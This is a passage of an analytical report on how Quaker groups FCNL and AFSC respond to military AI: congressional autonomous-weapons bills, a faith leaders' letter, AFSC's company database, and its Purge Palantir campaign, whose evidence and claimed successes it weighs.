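The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that its rules stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would write the directive into law so that a future secretary could not quietly drop it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Tsotniashvili, a specialist quoted in the journal, called this a step forward but warned that without ways to hold people accountable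 it might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

The House Armed Services Committee wanted the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, which would bring software like Maven under it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension a "big change". But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human control over autonomous weapons.

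Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (H.R. 9729), in the House on 17 July. It would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping any use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. For intentionally lethal uses, it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). It would exempt missile defence (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026), presumably because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide.

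The bill would accept either approval or oversight. Approval means someone agrees to a strike before it happens, but oversight could mean only that someone watches a screen and can intervene. Hurried approval isn't worth much either, and Small Wars Journal's commentary warns that the answer cannot be reduced to "who clicks last". The bill would still improve on a policy the secretary can change at will, and naming a responsible commander would make it harder to blame the machine afterwards.

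None of these measures would ban autonomous weapons as FCNL has asked, and FCNL does not appear to have publicly endorsed either the Senate's provisions or H.R. 9729. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists Council for a Livable World, Common Defense and Win Without War as supporters of the bill, but the list is explicitly incomplete. FCNL's recommendations on the NDAA don't mention a particular AI bill. FCNL could support weaker measures as a first step, as QUNO does in seeking a treaty that would permit some autonomous weapons, but it has not publicly explained what it would accept short of a ban.

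Congress has little time left to pass any of these measures. The House and Senate must agree on a single NDAA, and in the autumn the Center for American Progress was still urging them to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. H.R. 9729 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, alone or as part of a larger bill. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will set the agenda. In *The “First 100 Days”* (2026), FCNL treats the midterm elections as a vote against "endless wars" and an opportunity to change American foreign policy.

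### The faith leaders' letter

On 17 April 2026 twenty people, most of them religious leaders or scholars, asked the armed services committees to limit autonomous weapons by law. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has Jewish, Catholic, Buddhist and Latter-day Saint signatories. Neither FCNL nor any other Quaker body signed it.

This is surprising at first, since the Policy Committee had expected FCNL's staff to join interfaith coalitions and sign letters. The letter also addresses decision-support systems better than FCNL's own recommendations do. Under its proposal, a person would have to examine each AI-recommended target, confirm that an attack complies with the rules of war and then authorise it.

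However, the signatories also wrote that their traditions "do not oppose the use of technology in the defense of our nation". FCNL rejects all war, so it could not easily have agreed to that sentence. This may be why it did not sign, or it may not have been asked.

The letter's central demand is popular. Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* cites a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. Few people would defend giving AI sole control of these decisions, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

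### Priorities for 2027 and 2028

FCNL also sets narrower priorities for each two-year Congress, drawing on suggestions from hundreds of Quaker meetings and churches. A paragraph on AI in a draft from August 2026 said the technology was developing too fast for people to monitor and regulate easily, and that FCNL would need to consider it in all its work.

FCNL's annual meeting adopted the priorities in November with that commitment intact (FCNL, *This Week in the World*, 2026; FCNL, *Legislative Priorities for the 120th Congress*, 2026). *Legislative Priorities* mentions AI in its preamble but not in any of the seven priorities that follow. Staff therefore have a reason to raise AI in their work on issues such as elections or immigration, but no specific goal for it.

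The final wording on weapons is stronger than the August draft, which proposed only to "address" Congress's role in the development of newly emerging weapons. The version that Friends adopted in November calls on Congress to restrict "existing weapons and the development of new weapons". This gives FCNL's lobbyists a clear basis for opposing autonomous weapons, although the priority does not name them.

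## Campaigns against surveillance technology and its suppliers

Unlike FCNL, which tries to change the law, AFSC mostly tries to change what companies do. Its Action Center for Corporate Accountability researches which firms supply armies, prisons and immigration authorities, and publishes the findings for investors and local campaigners. In 2026 it campaigned against Palantir, the American data-analysis company behind the Maven targeting system.

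### The Investigate database

Investigate is AFSC's online database of companies involved in prisons, border control and military occupations. According to an AFSC fact sheet, it covers some 250 publicly traded companies in 65 industries, all with "documented, significant, and ongoing involvement". AFSC judges both a company's conduct and its product, so it can list firms that sell software to prison systems as well as firms that build cells.

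AFSC scores each company on the salience of the harm, the company's responsibility for it and its responsiveness. AFSC's *How to Invest* recommends divestment from only a limited number of companies, chosen partly by how they responded when investors raised concerns, so a listing is not in itself advice to sell.

A congregation with savings could start by checking its holdings against the database, which includes each security's standard identification codes. If it owned Palantir shares directly, it could write to the company, vote on shareholder resolutions or sell the shares. If it held them through a pooled fund, it would have to persuade the fund's manager to sell them, or move its money.

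The Presbyterian Church (USA) went through a similar process, according to AFSC's *Purge Palantir*, the campaign's main page. The church began talking to Palantir and GE Aerospace in 2024. In June 2026 it voted unanimously to sell its stock in both, worth about $2.5 million, after concluding that further talks would not change Palantir's position.

Selling shares doesn't directly take money from the company, because someone else buys them, and the seller gives up the right to vote. An investor who keeps the shares can still ask for changes. In *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, asked Palantir's board to commission an independent assessment of its work for the Department of Homeland Security. But the Presbyterians had already tried engagement for two years. If divestment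 works, it does so mainly by damaging a company's reputation, and even a small shareholder can contribute to that.

AFSC applies similar rules to its own investments, excluding weapons companies and military contractors and screening other companies for involvement in state violence and human rights violations. Other campaigners use the research too, including People & Planet, a British student network that drew on Investigate's border data for its divestment list.

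### The Gaza list and Amazon

AFSC keeps a separate list, *Companies Profiting from the Gaza Genocide*, which has 58 entries and covers firms that AFSC says provided "weapons and other military equipment" used in Israeli attacks since October 2023. "Genocide" is AFSC's term, and Israel rejects the accusation.

AFSC reports in its entry on Amazon that the Israeli military has publicly admitted using the company's cloud services, along with Google's and Microsoft's, to enhance its capabilities during the war. Amazon and Google also share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion 2021 contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The customers include the military, the security service Shin Bet, the police, the prison service and two weapons manufacturers.

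This shows that Amazon supplies the Israeli military, but not how its services contributed to any particular attack. Nimbus serves the whole government, so the contract's value is a poor measure of Amazon's military business. More seriously, AFSC claims that military intelligence uses Amazon's servers to store information on almost everyone in Gaza. If that is right, Amazon is supporting mass surveillance whether or not officers use the information to choose targets.

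It is debatable whether cloud storage counts as military equipment. AFSC applies its criterion even more loosely to AeroVironment, an American drone manufacturer. Israel asked to buy 200 of its drones, but AFSC says it is unclear whether the company delivered them or Israel used them. Investors therefore have reason to read the entries before acting on the list.

### How the Palantir campaign works

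AFSC's *What is Palantir?* is the Purge Palantir campaign's introduction to the company. It describes Palantir as "a weapons company disguised as a software start-up" that helps Israel plan military operations and helps US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carry out deportations. It urges readers to join or form a local group and press nearby institutions to cut all ties with the company.

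AFSC calls Palantir a "weapons company", and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has come close to doing the same. AFSC's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, its profile of the company on Investigate, quotes him as saying in February 2026 that "our weapons software is in every combat situation I'm aware of". But the label leaves out much of Palantir's business, since clients outside government, including hospitals and banks, provided 46% of its revenue in 2025.

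On 11 February 2026 AFSC published a map of institutions connected to Palantir. Its researchers had submitted 83 public records requests over two months and searched press releases, company presentations and tax filings, according to AFSC's *New map reveals Palantir ties with health systems and universities* (2026). They reported little-known ties with Johns Hopkins University, Rutgers, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and hospital networks across the country, and named investors such as the California teachers' pension fund.

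AFSC's *Find Palantir near you* explains that a campus may be on its map because it has a research contract with Palantir or because the company typically recruits there. Recruitment is a much weaker connection than a contract, so a student group would need to find out which applies before protesting. The map also leaves out many of Palantir's customers, including military and immigration clients.

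Supporters can use AFSC's web form, *Send letters to CEOs of companies using Palantir*, to write to corporations, universities and hospitals. AFSC urges them to demand that these institutions "divest from genocide and police surveillance". In practice, AFSC wants hospitals to end their contracts with Palantir, pension funds to sell their shares in it, and politicians to give up donations from its executives.

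This choice of targets makes sense. Quaker objections to deportations are unlikely to persuade ICE to drop Palantir, but a hospital depends on the goodwill of its patients and nurses and might switch suppliers. Losing enough such clients could hurt Palantir, because much of its revenue comes from outside government.

### What AFSC documents and what it infers

AFSC's evidence is strongest on contracts. By its count, ICE awarded Palantir $435 million between 2011 and June 2026, and the Defense Department awarded the company more than $2.67 billion between 2008 and June 2026. AFSC's *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026) links many of its figures to public federal spending records. Some of the largest sums, such as an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion, are ceilings on what the government may spend.

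There is also direct evidence that ICE wanted the software for deportations, so AFSC does not have to infer it. In the April 2025 contract notice, which Amnesty International quotes in its correspondence with Palantir, ICE asked for software to help with "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization" and to track people who leave the country on their own.

The software's effect is harder to establish. AFSC cites an ICE official, Matthew Elliston, who said Palantir's technology had raised the agency's success rate in locating people from around 27% to just under 80%. If he is right, the software enabled many arrests that ICE would not otherwise have made. But Elliston was describing a system his own agency had bought, so he may have had reason to make it look good.

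A further question is how responsible a supplier is for what its customers do. Suppose ICE uses Palantir's software to find a man's address and then arrests him unlawfully. Palantir helped to cause the arrest, but ICE chose whom to arrest and its agents broke the law. AFSC says little in its campaign material about how to divide the blame. Feng and Stanley (2026), two staff members at the American Civil Liberties Union, at least ask how culpable the company is for violations in the deportation drive in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*.

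A supplier bears some responsibility for foreseeable abuses if it knows how a customer uses its product, keeps improving the product and could withdraw. This is a good reason to hold Palantir partly responsible for its ICE work, since the contract states the purpose.

The evidence on Gaza is weaker. Palantir announced a "strategic partnership" with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024 to help the "war effort", so it was plainly supporting the Israeli military. But it denies involvement in Lavender and The Gospel, two AI systems Israel has used to generate targets. AFSC argues that this denial "leaves open the possibility" that Palantir powers a third system, Where's Daddy, which tracks people to their homes so that the military can bomb them there. Palantir's failure to deny powering Where's Daddy is not evidence that it does.

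AFSC also makes stronger claims in its campaign material than in its database. The database profile quotes Karp's biography as saying that Israel used Palantir's software in several Gaza raids "in which hostages were freed". The fact sheet mentions the raids but leaves out the hostages, and the press release on the map says Palantir helps Israel plan attacks on civilians. AFSC also says Maven "likely" picked the school at Minab, which is still unproven. Friends count integrity among their testimonies, and AFSC would lose little by keeping the profile's qualifications in its leaflets.

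### Palantir's replies

Palantir has answered similar accusations from other organisations in detail. On 10 July 2025 Amnesty International wrote to the company about "Catch and Revoke", the Trump administration's programme for revoking the visas of foreign students and others over their political views. Amnesty said that ImmigrationOS, Palantir's new software for ICE, had capabilities that matched the programme's, including social media monitoring. Amnesty's *Palantir* (2025) reprints the exchange.

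Palantir replied on 24 July that it did not provide the operating system for Catch and Revoke, which the State Department was leading, and that Amnesty had shown only a similarity between two systems. It also said it had no contract with Customs and Border Protection. Amnesty answered on 8 August that it had never claimed Palantir directly provided the platform, but it dropped its references to ImmigrationOS having open-source monitoring capabilities, to which Palantir had rightly objected.

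In the same letter, Palantir acknowledged that its recent expansion "does include work that directly serves ERO's mission". ERO (Enforcement and Removal Operations) is the branch of ICE that carries out deportations. In 2020 the company had told Amnesty that it had deliberately declined contracts with ERO because it shared concerns about serious human rights violations. Palantir therefore confirmed AFSC's central claim about deportations, although it rebutted a claim about students.

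The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, pressed Palantir further. In a letter of 6 March 2026, Palantir (2026) denied building a "master database" across federal departments. It said that ICE uses an application called ELITE to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders, and that its software logs every action so that investigators can detect misuse.

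The denial of a master database does count against AFSC's claim, in its explainer, that Palantir combines data into "a single, gigantic dataset". EFF argues instead that Palantir's tools let an agent search several databases through one interface, which for the agent can have much the same effect. AFSC could adopt EFF's more careful wording without weakening its case.

Palantir's account of ELITE is less convincing. EFF cites sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used the application to decide where to carry out sweeps, drawing on sources including health data from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A leaked user guide also includes instructions for turning off filters and displaying every target in a dataset. The testimony and the guide suggest a much broader use than looking up named individuals. Audit logs do not resolve the matter, because they record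 what agents do but can prevent misuse only if someone acts on them.

Palantir also defends working with difficult customers, arguing that disengaging does not improve human rights, that software can protect privacy while helping officials do their jobs, and that contractors should not set government policy. Few people would want a software company to decide which laws ICE enforces, but declining a contract isn't setting policy, and Palantir says it regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values. Its case for engagement would be stronger if it could point to an abuse it had prevented at ICE. When EFF asked what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed, Palantir gave no specific examples.

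### The successes AFSC lists

AFSC's campaign page lists many "Activism Wins", some from as early as 2019. A blog post by the pseudonymous Dissent (2025), *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*, confirms one of them, an academic protest that led a privacy conference to stop taking Palantir's money. The 2026 campaign came too late to have caused this, and AFSC does not say it did; the heading credits activists in general.

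The most prominent recent development is the British government's decision on Palantir's contract to run a data platform for the National Health Service. AFSC correctly says that the government will end the contract in 2029, but *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the decision also extended it by two years, which Palantir welcomed. Ministers could have used a break clause to end the contract in February 2027. Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a review found switching suppliers so quickly would be too disruptive.

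The contract began in March 2024 and could have run for seven years, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. It will end about two years before that limit and about two years after the earliest possible end date. The health minister, James Frith, did not say whether Palantir may bid for the next contract.

British campaigners disagreed about how much to celebrate. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) announced a victory in its headline, while Hegarty's *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), written for the legal campaign group Foxglove, attached "a big health warning" to the news. Hegarty credits Foxglove and a coalition of campaigners, MPs and NHS staff with putting pressure on the government, and AFSC credits health workers, patients and civil society. Neither account gives AFSC a role.

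Two Australian companies are also on the list. Information Age's *Coles dumps Palantir after pressure campaign* (2026) reported that the supermarket chain Coles had confirmed it would not renew its contract. The activist group GetUp had gathered more than 85,000 signatures and put digital billboards near 700 stores. Coles said only that it and Palantir had agreed to end their partnership, but GetUp's claim to have influenced the decision is plausible because the announcement came a few weeks before a shareholder vote.

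AFSC says the bank Westpac "confirmed" that it would end its contract with Palantir. This overstates the evidence, because a Westpac spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it, according to Information Age's *Westpac reportedly dumping Palantir after public pressure* (2026). Westpac did confirm an outside review of its human rights rules for technology suppliers. GetUp and an investment platform withdrew a shareholder resolution after the bank agreed to the review, which is good evidence that their pressure led to it.

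In London, Mayor Sadiq Khan blocked a £50 million police contract with Palantir. Information Age confirms the decision and Palantir's legal action over it. AFSC says activists had called for the contract to be dropped, but reports that the formal reason was a breach of procurement rules. Khan may have welcomed that reason to block Palantir, or he might have blocked any supplier that broke the rules.

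The best evidence of AFSC's own influence comes from New York. AFSC says that its public records request revealed a contract between Palantir and the city's public hospitals, that The Intercept reported on it, and that community groups demanded its end. In March 2026 hospital leaders said they would not renew the contract. If AFSC's account is right, its request made it easier for people to campaign against the contract by making them aware of it. The account doesn't show whether the hospitals would have renewed the contract without the protests.

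The evidence for the other items comes largely from AFSC, and the motives behind them are mixed. The Dutch pension fund ABP, which had held €825 million of Palantir stock, sold its stake and cited risks and costs as well as sustainability. KBC, a Belgian asset manager, removed the company from its socially responsible funds after deciding that more than 5% of its revenue came from military contracts. More than a dozen American politicians gave away, returned or promised to refuse money linked to Palantir. One of them, Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House bill on autonomous weapons, told AFSC that she had redirected hers, so she at least knew of AFSC's interest in the issue.

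These campaigns have not visibly reduced the work AFSC most objects to. By AFSC's counts, ICE's total awards to Palantir rose from $287 million in March 2026 to $435 million in June.

### Changing the law and changing the supplier

A campaign against a supplier can fail to stop a military project even when the supplier withdraws. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, but Palantir took over the work. The Pentagon kept its targeting system, and the main change was the contractor that built it.

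Palantir may be harder to replace. AFSC reports that ICE could not find another company with a comparable case-management system, and that it returned to another Palantir product in 2024 after an in-house replacement failed. If Palantir withdrew, ICE might lose capabilities for some time. But this dependence also gives ICE a reason to pay well to keep the company. And a hospital that cancels its Palantir contract does not directly stop deportations.

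If Congress instead barred ICE from using Medicaid records to find people, the ban would apply equally to Palantir, its rivals and ICE's own programmers. Palantir's defence supports this approach, since the company says that elected governments should set policy and that it follows data-sharing law.

FCNL takes this legal route in its recommendations on the NDAA, asking Congress to prohibit the use of AI in domestic surveillance. Such a ban would not cover older methods. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies inevitably collect some Americans' messages too, and officials can search for these by name without AI. In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement for such searches on a tied vote, and Congress renewed the law for two years,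 so the question came back in 2026.

That vote shows that the legal route can be slow and uncertain. AFSC's supporters can win over a single hospital without waiting for Congress to act. They can also seek local rules that outlast a single contract. According to AFSC, Chicago's mayor signed a procurement policy in August 2026 that would keep the city from doing business with companies implicated in mass deportations, and the mayor's team named Palantir as an example. Such a policy also covers any competitor that takes on the same work, but it applies only to the city's own contracts.
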